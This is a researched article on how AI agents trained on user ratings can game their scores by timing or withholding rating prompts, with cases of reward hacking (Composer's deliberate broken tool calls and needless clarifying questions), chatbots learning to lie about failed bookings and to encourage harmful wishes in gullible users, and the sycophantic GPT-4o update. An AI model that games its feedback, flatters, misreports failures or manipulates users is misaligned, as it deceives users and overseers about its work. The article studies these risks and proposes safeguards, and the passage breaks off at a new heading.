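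The leveling off also casts doubt on the 2019 version's projection that the published private scores would reach the top of their scale in about seven years if they kept rising at the initial rate.

Filippas and colleagues expect rating inflation to be worst where raters have met or dealt with the person they rate, as on Uber or Airbnb, and milder where people rate films or products. In early 2017, nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago had a five-star rating. Removing the fear of retaliation doesn't help much. When Airbnb began revealing guests' and hosts' reviews at the same time, the share of five-star ratings fell by 1.2%.

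## What an AI agent gains by choosing when to ask

Staff who plead for a 10 have to guess what rating the customer would otherwise give. An *AI agent*, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user over many steps, can base its guess on the whole conversation. If its developer rewards it for good ratings and lets it decide when the rating prompt appears, it can raise its score by choosing which conversations users rate. How much it gains depends on how the developer turns ratings into reward. Under some simple rules, the agent gets no extra reward for treating its unhappiest users better.

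### A model with three kinds of user

In the model, at the end of a conversation, the agent predicts the rating the user would give and decides whether to ask for it. The developer converts the ratings into a reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat behavior that earned more reward. For now, we assume that the agent predicts perfectly, that every user who is asked answers honestly, and that nobody rates without being asked.

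Suppose 40% of conversations delight the user, who would give 4.8 on average. Another 40% satisfy the user, who would give 4.0, and 20% annoy the user, who would give 2.0. The true mean rating is

**0.4 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.92**

The simplest reward is the average of the ratings the agent collects. Asking everyone gives an average of 3.92. Leaving out the annoyed users raises it to 4.4, and leaving out the satisfied ones as well raises it to 4.8. A new rating raises the average only if it is higher than the average, so as the average rises, there are fewer users whose ratings would raise it further.

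A developer could instead subtract 3 from each rating and add up the results, counting a conversation without a prompt as zero. Scoring a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0 works the same way. A delighted user adds 1.8, a satisfied one adds 1.0 and an annoyed one subtracts 1.0. Asking everyone yields 0.92 per conversation, and skipping the annoyed users yields 1.12. The agent does ask satisfied users under this rule, because their ratings add to the total, and the average rating it collects is 4.4.

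If the developer counts every conversation without a rating prompt as a 1, an agent that skips the annoyed users replaces their 2.0 with a 1 and lowers its mean rating from 3.92 to 3.72. The agent then does best by asking everyone, since no user can rate it below 1.

The developer can also have the system pick conversations at random, which makes the expected average 3.92 however well the agent predicts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does roughly this. It sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and users can set the probability of being asked in a settings file, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic also says it won't train its models on the answers. Such scores can still influence which version of a model a company chooses, as counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do at OpenAI.

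The rules differ in the value they assign to an unrated conversation. The agent gains by asking whenever it predicts a rating above that value.

| Reward rule | Value of an unasked conversation | Whom the agent asks | Average it collects | Reward for lifting annoyed users from 2.0 to 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of collected ratings | The current average | Delighted users | 4.8 | 0 |
| Sum of (rating − 3) | 3 | Delighted and satisfied users | 4.4 | 0 |
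| Unasked counts as 1 | 1 | Everyone | 3.92 | 0.2 |
| System picks at random | The agent has no choice | Whoever the system picks | 3.92 | 0.2 |

Counting silence as 1 works less well when most users ignore the prompt. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports that users rated only about 5% of interactions on a platform for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. If the developer counts ignored prompts as 1, the mean reward at that response rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3.92, or about 1.15. Doubling the response rate would add about 0.15, while raising annoyed users' ratings from 2.0 to 3.0 would add 0.01. The agent would therefore gain far more by nagging people to answer than by serving them better. Leaving ignored prompts out of the average would instead reward the agent for showing annoyed users a prompt that is easy to ignore.

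### Better service that earns nothing

Suppose the agent learns to handle its worst conversations better, so that annoyed users would give 3.0 instead of 2.0. The true mean rises by 0.2 to 4.12. If the reward is the average of collected ratings, it stays at 4.8, because the agent never asks those users. Under the sum rule, the improvement also adds no reward, since a rating of 3 and a missing rating both count as zero. The agent would have to get those users' ratings above 3 to increase its reward.

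Under the average rule, the agent gains nothing by turning a satisfied user into a delighted one, because the average among delighted users is still 4.8. It gains only by pleasing delighted users more, even if everyone else becomes less satisfied. Suppose a chattier style raises delighted users from 4.8 to 4.9 and lowers satisfied ones from 4.0 to 3.0. The true mean falls from 3.92 to 3.56, but the reward rises by 0.1. A developer who watched only the collected average would keep the change. The sum rule would at least penalize this change, since the reward would drop from 1.12 to 0.76 per conversation.

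### How well an agent can predict

No agent can predict ratings perfectly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested predictions on 6,474 AI assistant replies that 90 Chinese users had scored from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study. General-purpose language models used as judges gave scores that correlated with the users' own at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge that also had notes on how the same user had rated other kinds of task reached 0.36. On the OpenHands platform, the best model reached 0.29 using 15 features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the project.

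The three-group example shows what a correlation of that size is worth. Suppose the agent recognizes a user's true group with probability *r* and otherwise guesses at random, with odds of 40, 40 and 20. The correlation between its guess and the real rating is then exactly *r*, and the users it takes to be delighted would give an average of

**3.92 + 0.88 × *r***

With *r* at 0.36, an agent that asks only those users collects an average rating of 4.24, which is 0.32 too high. This error is well below the 0.88 that perfect prediction would produce, but eight times the weekend effect that Bayerl and colleagues measured.

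An agent can earn better ratings by asking rarely and only when the signs of success are clearest. *EgoVeil* (2026) describes a system that makes privacy decisions about video filmed from the wearer's point of view and chooses which ones to check with the user. When it could ask about only 5% of its decisions, 39.6% of those it picked would have been wrong, compared with 15.9% of a random selection. This was intended, because the system learns most from answers about decisions it is unsure of. But judging it by those answers alone would put its error rate at about two and a half times the real figure. An agent rewarded for its ratings could use the same kind of signal to do the opposite and ask when it is most confident of success.

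Sometimes a simple trigger is enough. Steam's prompt based on playing time added almost entirely positive reviews, and the store's daily total of reviews roughly quadrupled to about 70,000, according to Chen and colleagues.

Annoyed users can rate without a prompt if the interface has a rating button, which limits what the agent can hide. If one in ten of them did so, the average rating collected by an agent with perfect predictions would fall from 4.8 to 4.67, so most of the gain would remain.

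### Asking before the user has tested the work

An agent can also raise its score by choosing the moment within a task, even if every user gets a prompt. Suppose users rate an agent's code 4.6 when it arrives, but the code later fails for 25% of them, who would then give 2.0. If the prompt comes after they have tested the code, the average is

**0.75 × 4.6 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 3.95**

Asking at delivery therefore adds 0.65 to the rating. The whole increase is reporting shift, because the same people rate the same code. Picking users at random changes who answers but doesn't remove the shift, because the agent still chooses when to ask.

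An agent that eliminated the failures would gain the full 0.65 if the rating prompt comes after testing, but nothing if it comes at delivery. In the second case, it might even score higher by skipping its own tests. Suppose skipping them gets the code to users sooner, which raises the delivery rating to 4.65, but also raises the failure rate to 40%. The score after testing would then fall to 3.59.

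On the OpenHands platform, an agent can influence when users are asked for a rating, even though it doesn't control the prompt. The platform asks for one to five stars after each *work segment*, which begins when the user sends a command and ends when the agent decides to stop working. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues chose this moment so that each rating would refer to a specific task that had just ended, which is a sound reason. In their example screenshot, though, the stars appear directly below a message in which the agent calls its own code thoroughly tested and production-ready. A user who rates at that point has little besides the message to judge the work by.

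Later prompts record some of the failures, because users often come back when their code breaks, and the study averages all the ratings in a session. If everyone in the example rated at delivery, and those whose code failed rated again with a 2.0, the overall average would be 4.28, halfway between 3.95 and 4.6. This assumes that people keep rating, which few do, and users who give up never see another prompt. Sessions on GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than those on Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers took as a sign that people were abandoning their tasks earlier.

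### Other routes to a higher score

An agent that controls neither who gets a prompt nor when can still shape the conversation that leads up to it.

An AI agent can delay bad news until after the user is asked for a rating. Suppose an AI travel agent has booked the hotel but can't get the flight. If it reports the hotel and stops, the user sees the rating prompt after hearing only good news, and learns about the flight in the next message.

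An AI agent can avoid hard requests, as some car salespeople did when they turned away buyers they expected to complain. If the agent refuses half of the conversations that would have ended in annoyance, and the developer counts only those it accepted, its mean rating rises from 3.92 to 4.13, even though the users it refused got no help. Asking for ratings on a random sample of conversations doesn't prevent this if the sample includes only those the agent accepted.

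An agent that chooses when to ask can also choose what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests whether a shopping agent can steer a user who always tells the truth. The simulated user is choosing between two products with three attributes each, and says how much they care about the two attributes the agent names. One version of the agent is told to ask about a useful trade-off. Another is told to name the sponsored product's strongest attribute and leave out the competitor's strongest. The user answers honestly, but the agent never learns how much they value the attribute it left out. An agent that collects ratings could similarly ask "How clear was my explanation?" after giving a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

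An AI agent can also hint at a good score, for instance by writing "Glad we got that working!" just before the rating prompt. Salespeople can't easily tell whether asking for a good rating helps, but training compares thousands of conversations with different endings, so if some wording raises ratings, an agent that tries it is likely to keep using it.

Finally, the agent can change what the user expects. Satisfaction depends partly on how the result compares with expectations, so an agent that warns that a routine job might be impossible gets more credit for finishing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models users whose standards an AI system can alter, so that the same outcome earns a different score depending on what came before. It shows that existing training methods may reward such influence. It also compares eight definitions of what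 a well-behaved system should aim for and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

### Why the agent needs no intention to do this

The agent doesn't have to want a high score or know what a rating is. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent to make behavior that earned more reward more likely. Suppose the developer trains only on rated conversations and compares each rating with the agent's recent average.

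1. At first the agent shows prompts at random, and its average is 3.92.
2. Ratings from annoyed users are 1.92 below the average, so the algorithm makes prompts less likely in conversations that resemble theirs. Ratings from delighted users are 0.88 above it, so prompts become more likely there. Satisfied users, at 0.08 above, make little difference.
3. As the annoyed users drop out, the average climbs to about 4.4. A satisfied user's 4.0 is now 0.4 below it.
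4. Prompts to satisfied users become rarer too, and the average approaches 4.8.

The algorithm has made the same selection as a manager who tells staff to survey only happy customers, although nobody gave that instruction. An agent could also make this selection deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the term *reward-seeker* for a model that optimizes for what it believes the grader rewards, and such a model might reason about the best time to ask.

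*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether training can spread a habit nobody rewarded. Its simplest experiment uses a toy model with 512 situations and 16 possible actions in each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Each action also had a *trait* that correlated with quality but didn't appear in the reward function. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

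The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation's main term gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by mean success. The selection effect in a collected rating, Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*), has the same form. Asking for ratings when users are happy could be such a trait. If the conversations in which an agent does this also earn more reward, the habit will become more common even though the developer never mentioned timing.

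Models don't learn every available exploit during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that planted biases in the grader scoring a model's answers. On both datasets in the study, models learned to exploit the grader's preferences for particular wording and for self-praise, and its scores kept rising while an unbiased score fell or stalled. But they didn't exploit a preference for a certain tone on one dataset or a preference for a certain format on the other. How soon the exploitation began also varied widely. An agent can learn to ask for ratings selectively only if it sometimes does so by chance and the difference in reward is large enough to stand out from the noise.

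### Theories of agents that influence their own reward

Researchers studied the general problem before developers began training chatbots on thumbs-up counts. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyzed agents that learn their goals while already acting on them. Their main example is a child who chooses a career by asking one parent. If the parent says "banker", the child's goal becomes banking, which gives a reward of 10 because it is easy to achieve. If the parent says "doctor", the goal becomes medicine, which gives a reward of 1. When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

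The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change what it learns on average. A process is *unriggable* if no behavior changes the expected result, and *uninfluenceable* if it meets the stricter condition that the result depends only on facts about the world outside the agent's control.

The distinction matters because an agent can abuse an unriggable process too. In one example, a coin flip decides whether a chess program is rewarded when White wins or when Black wins, and the rewarded side is meant to be the one the program plays. The program can swap the two goals before the flip. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

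Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, it treats the two goals as equally likely, so it values walking straight to the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would settle the goal as medicine, which is worth less than 1. The agent therefore takes the money without asking, although its reward under the correct goal is −0.1.

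The rating agent skips annoyed users under the sum rule for the same reason. In both cases an unasked question has a default value, and the agent doesn't ask when the answer would be worth less.

An agent also sometimes asks when it already knows the answer. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money, because it needed her answer on record. It earned 9.5, instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. Similarly, an agent rewarded through ratings gains by prompting a user it already knows is delighted.

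The paper defines the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. In its example, the agent can easily rig a reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, by writing it itself, but can't easily rig the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The equivalent for ratings is *y*, the score a user would give in response to a neutral question at a fixed time, but nobody observes *y* directly.

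Other researchers model observing the reward as a choice in itself, which fits a rating prompt more closely. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the agent sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a *monitor*, a separate process that determines when the agent sees its reward and that the agent can affect. In the paper's example, a household robot gets feedback only when its owner is home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is just as bad.

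The same paper uses a toy problem to show what goes wrong when an agent treats a missing reward as zero. The agent moves among three locations, A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring without penalty on each move. Its best possible total is 0, from going back and forth between B and C. But if it counts unseen rewards as zero, it can move between A and B without asking, never see the negative rewards on that route, and arrive at an apparent total of 2.

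*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that assuming unseen rewards are high can also fail. If an agent must take a penalty to press a button before it can see any reward, an optimistic agent never presses it, because it already assumes that every unseen reward is high. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent assumes the worst about any reward it can never observe, much as a developer might score a conversation as 1 if the user wasn't asked to rate it. Such an agent won't open a treasure chest if it can't rule out a snake inside. Pessimism could also discourage the agent from trying things whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so a second part of the algorithm sends it to observe whatever rewards it can.

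Most of this work uses small problems in which the agent can visit every situation many times. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) extends this work to agents that have to generalize from monitored situations to unmonitored ones, as any agent that talks to the public must.

In a monitored problem, the agent's goal includes the rewards it can't see, so a robot that avoids its owner is making a mistake. But a developer who trains an agent on ratings has only the ratings that came in. Dissatisfaction that nobody recorded doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training rewards the agent for avoiding unhappy users, and a better learning algorithm would only make it do so more reliably.

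The developer therefore has to change how the feedback reaches the agent. One approach is to separate the action a person judges from the action the agent takes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) does this by sampling the two independently, so that an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't raise the score for that same action. Randomly choosing which conversations to rate is similar, because whether a conversation is scored doesn't depend on what the agent does.

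## How AI systems trained on user ratings have behaved

Several AI models trained on user feedback have learned to win approval, or avoid disapproval, without doing better work. A coding agent learned to avoid steps that could count against it, experimental chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings, and an update to ChatGPT flattered its users. None of these systems controlled a rating prompt. In current products, the surrounding software usually controls the prompt, and some customer-service bots come with settings that favor asking satisfied customers for ratings.

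### Coding assistants that learned when to hold back

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained this model on its users' choices. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

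**0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25**

Cursor's model does best to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, which suggests that the model mostly dropped ones they would have rejected. Cursor wanted this result because bad suggestions distract programmers. But a model that learned to ask for ratings only when it expected good ones would hide complaints.

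Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version about every five hours. The agent learned a kind of restraint that Cursor did not want. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the agent avoided bad rewards.

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure never counted. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.
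- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it lost nothing for code it had not written. Some such questions are useful, but the reward never turned against asking too many, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

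In both cases the agent kept its likely failures out of the scored sample, much as a call-centre worker does by transferring an angry caller. These cases are the best evidence that a deployed model can learn to influence whether users judge its work. However, Composer's reward came from users' reactions rather than ratings, and Cursor does not report how often either behaviour occurred.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done complain. The argument is weaker for these two tricks, because they kept bad outcomes out of the reward. Training on real users did help overall. In a live comparison, users of the retrained Composer 1.5 sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code.

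### Chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reports the main early experiment on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round of training, the model talked to the simulated users, they marked some conversations as especially good or bad, and an algorithm made the model more likely to produce the good kind. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four types.

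| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making that choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

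The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model, also developed it.

The booking setting is the closest to the earlier example of the AI travel agent that reports the good news and stops. The booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Sometimes it said that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it acted as though it had never tried to book and asked for more details, which resembles Composer's needless questions.

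Most people would not reward a therapist chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2% of users did. The background text for those users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when the background text did not call them gullible.

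An agent choosing whom to ask for a rating would also need to tell from the conversation how a user will respond. The experiment probably makes this look easier than it is, since the researchers wrote the clues into the users' descriptions. As earlier figures showed, predictions of real users' ratings correlate only weakly with the scores people give.

Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards, with mixed results.

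- **Extra safety training.** They mixed examples from standard safety datasets into each round, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, and the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.
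- **Standard tests.** Public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the scores matched those of the original model.
- **Reading the model's reasoning.** When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

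The users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues were artificial, and the researchers call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users reward them. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human evaluators' judgments made models better at misleading those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

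### The flattering ChatGPT update

Real users' ratings were part of the reward in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

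OpenAI's update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favor agreeable answers. The company did not publish a test of the ratings reward on its own, so it is unclear whether the reward would have caused the problem without the other changes.

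OpenAI's failure to catch the sycophancy before release is better documented. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, its general tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

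ChatGPT users choose when to click the thumbs buttons, so the model had no control over when they rated. A random sample of conversations would not have caught the flattery either, because people liked it at the time. In the earlier formula, *y* itself had risen, although the answers were no better. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. There the company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking future releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user comparisons look good.

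### Customers who say thank you for a failure

User feedback can also mislead a model that isn't trying to please anyone. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked by day and retrained themselves at night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Each attempt ended with a reaction from a simulated user, and a judge decided whether the model should learn from that attempt. Kongsilp compared several kinds of judge over 127 runs, or "lives", which lasted from 14 days to a year.

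One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version mistook polite disappointment for praise, assigning a probability of more than 90% that a user who wrote "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" was fully satisfied. The next version still mistook some polite give-ups for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. For two weeks, four of the five models that learned from it performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work.

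On a customer-service test, the judge interpreted the simulated customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. Interpreting reactions better can't fix this, since the customers had no more information to give. A rating prompt that appears before the user has tested the code has the same problem.

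In the 14-day runs on a simulated shopping site, the larger the share of failures among a model's lessons, the worse its final performance tended to be (rank correlation −0.81 across 97 runs). Kongsilp used very small models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model might cope better with a few bad lessons, but it still couldn't learn from a customer's thanks that a booking was missing from the database.

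### Models that act on what they think earns reward

None of these cases requires a model to know that anyone is scoring it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, with OpenAI, tested whether models act on beliefs about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

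Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 other coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader over users or developers more often, while their choices between users and developers changed little.

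The o3 versions had received no safety training and were not the product that OpenAI released. The study used an automated grader and did not test whether a model would treat users' star ratings the same way. These results suggest that a model that believed star ratings were its reward might pursue them at the user's expense.

### Who triggers the request in current products

Some of the main chat and coding assistants prompt users for ratings, as Anthropic's Claude Code does, while others let users decide when to give them. In Anthropic's Claude chat product for organizations, members can rate replies with a thumb button unless the organization's owner turns this off, according to *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out models, has a thumbs-down button only if the organization enables it. Users of Google's Gemini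 Code Assist can send feedback from the code editor or fill in a survey, according to *Provide Gemini Code Assist feedback*.

Customer-service bots give the company that deploys them more control, and their default settings can favor good scores. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building such bots, the ready-made ending asks "Did that answer your question?" According to Microsoft's *Work with system topics*, a customer who answers "Yes" then gets the satisfaction question, while one who answers "No" goes to a human representative. This is review gating, except that the score goes to the company instead of an app store.

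How a conversation ends also affects the company's count of solved problems. Microsoft's *Measure success*, a training exercise for people who build these bots, explains that the system assumes a customer who leaves without answering the closing question got what they needed. The exercise also shows how to ask the question automatically when a language model is running the conversation, by triggering it when the agent completes its plan. The builder sets this trigger, but the agent influences when the question appears by deciding that it has finished, as on the OpenHands platform. Microsoft also sells a separate survey agent that asks for a score at the end of a call or chat, so the agent that did the work is not the one asking.

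According to Intercom's help page, companies that use its customer-service bot, Fin, can have it send a satisfaction survey after a positive reply such as "Ok, thanks", after the customer falls silent, or both. If a company picks only the first option, the survey is a success-triggered prompt. Fin waits 30 seconds after a positive reply in case the customer has another question. If the customer asks one and then replies positively again, the survey reappears so that they can change their rating.

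Intercom's developer guide *Submit a CSAT rating* states that Fin "decides when to ask" for a rating, following the settings the company chose. Fin still has some influence over when the survey appears. In *Can I Turn off Fin asking me (as an intercom user)* (Bujouves, 2026), a thread on Intercom's forum about how to stop Fin's questions, a member of Intercom's support team explained that Fin writes its own follow-up question after a direct answer unless the company supplies one. A customer's cheerful reply to that question can trigger the survey. A bot that learned which wording draws a "thanks" would therefore get more surveys from pleased customers, although Intercom's help page says the ratings are used for reports and does not mention training on them.

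Ada, another customer-service company, shows its survey when the customer closes the chat, whatever the outcome. For email, it waits until the thread has been silent for 72 hours, according to Ada's *CSAT configuration*. These are fairly neutral moments, but companies can also withhold the survey from chosen customers. Ada's *CSAT survey configuration* gives the example of a customer whose transfer to a human failed to connect. A company might reasonably not want to blame the bot for a failed connection, but withholding the survey also leaves out customers who have good reason to be unhappy.

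### Instruction files that teach agents to time prompts

Coding agents now also write rating prompts for other people's apps, and they can load instructions for doing so. skills.sh's *Rating Prompt Strategy* (2026), one such instruction file, has about 2,700 installs. It is designed to get an app high ratings and few low ones by optimizing when, how and to whom the app shows review prompts. Its main rule is to ask only users who have already got some value from the app, preferably at a moment of success.

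Human developers have followed the same advice for years, and giving it breaks no app store rule. The file does misstate how Apple and Google treat an app's old ratings. It may have a larger effect on developers who never thought about timing, since an agent with this file would routinely add a success trigger to their apps. The file concerns the app's ratings and contains no instruction for an agent to seek good ratings for its own work.

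### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gave a model control over its own rating prompts, so the claim that an agent would learn to ask only pleased users is a prediction. It is based on Composer's avoidance of scored failures, the Tab model's ability to predict rejection, and the 2% result. The size of the effect in practice is unknown. The lack of reported incidents is only weak reassurance, because most products give the model little control over when users rate it.

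Williams and colleagues published their code, and modest changes to it would allow a direct test of whether a model learns to ask for ratings strategically. The model would get one extra action, showing a rating prompt, and would earn reward only from the ratings that followed. Because the users are simulated, researchers could record the score every user would have given, including those the model never asked, and compare the average collected rating with the average across all users as training continues.

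## Setting rules for asking that the rated party cannot exploit

Nobody has tested an AI agent that controls its own rating prompts, but a firm can remove that control without waiting for a test. The seven-step procedure for doing this also applies to sellers and staff.

1. Take the decision to ask away from the rated party.
2. Draw interactions at random and record the ask probability.
3. Set the delay by when the customer can judge the result.
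4. Word the request neutrally.
5. Have a third party send it.
6. Don't tell the rated party which interactions the draw picked.
7. Keep single scores out of pay or reward.

The best existing model is HCAHPS, the survey that the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs to compare hospitals. According to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026), the scores published in April 2026 drew on about 2.32 million surveys from 4,349 hospitals. The scores affect hospital payments, so hospitals have good reason to try to raise them.

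### Taking the decision away from the rated party

A hospital sends a list of discharged patients to a survey firm, which removes ineligible patients and draws the sample. The hospital could still leave unhappy patients off the list, much as Meriton kept critical guests from getting TripAdvisor's emails. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) therefore strongly encourages hospitals to send the whole list, apart from patients who asked for no publicity or whom state rules exclude. A hospital that removes patients itself must report how many it removed in each category, which would make a sudden increase in removals visible.

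The objection is that the rated party often has information that a survey system lacks. A hotel may know that a guest was called home to a funeral, but a random draw can still select that guest for a survey. A written list of exclusions deals with the predictable cases. CMS excludes prisoners and patients discharged to hospices or nursing homes, among others. Some customers will still get an unwelcome email, and the firm has to share customer records with whoever does the asking. Apple and Google limit developers' control only in part, since they cap the number of prompts but let developers choose the moment.

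### Drawing at random and recording the probability

The system needs to record every interaction, including those it doesn't select for a rating prompt. For each one, it records the probability of asking, the result of the random draw, whether the prompt reached the customer and whether the customer answered. The record should also include customer requests that were refused, transferred or abandoned. Otherwise, the rated party can raise its score by turning away difficult customers.

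HCAHPS requires a random sample every month in which each eligible patient has a chance of selection. The simplest method uses one rate throughout, such as 40% of each day's discharges. A hospital may use different rates for different wards or weeks only if CMS approves, and it must then supply the data needed for weighting.

CMS also shows how to work out the number of requests. A hospital needs at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters, so it aims for 335 to be safe. If 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest reply, the number to sample is

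**335 / (0.83 × 0.26) ≈ 1,551 a year, or about 129 a month**

At the 5% response rate on the OpenHands coding platform, collecting 335 ratings would take 6,700 rating requests. A small firm may never have that many customers. If so, it should ask all of them, as CMS tells small hospitals to do. Asking everyone is still a rule set in advance, with an ask probability of 1.

A hospital that reaches 300 surveys early must keep surveying patients, because otherwise it could stop while its score looked good. Suppose a shop's customers would rate it 4.5 in three weeks of the month and 3.0 in the week its deliveries failed. With equal numbers of ratings each week, the average is 4.13, but the shop would report 4.5 if it paused its requests during the bad week.

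Random asking also uses up requests on people who won't give five stars. This is a disadvantage for an app developer who can prompt each user only three times a year, but it doesn't harm people who read the score.

### Setting the delay

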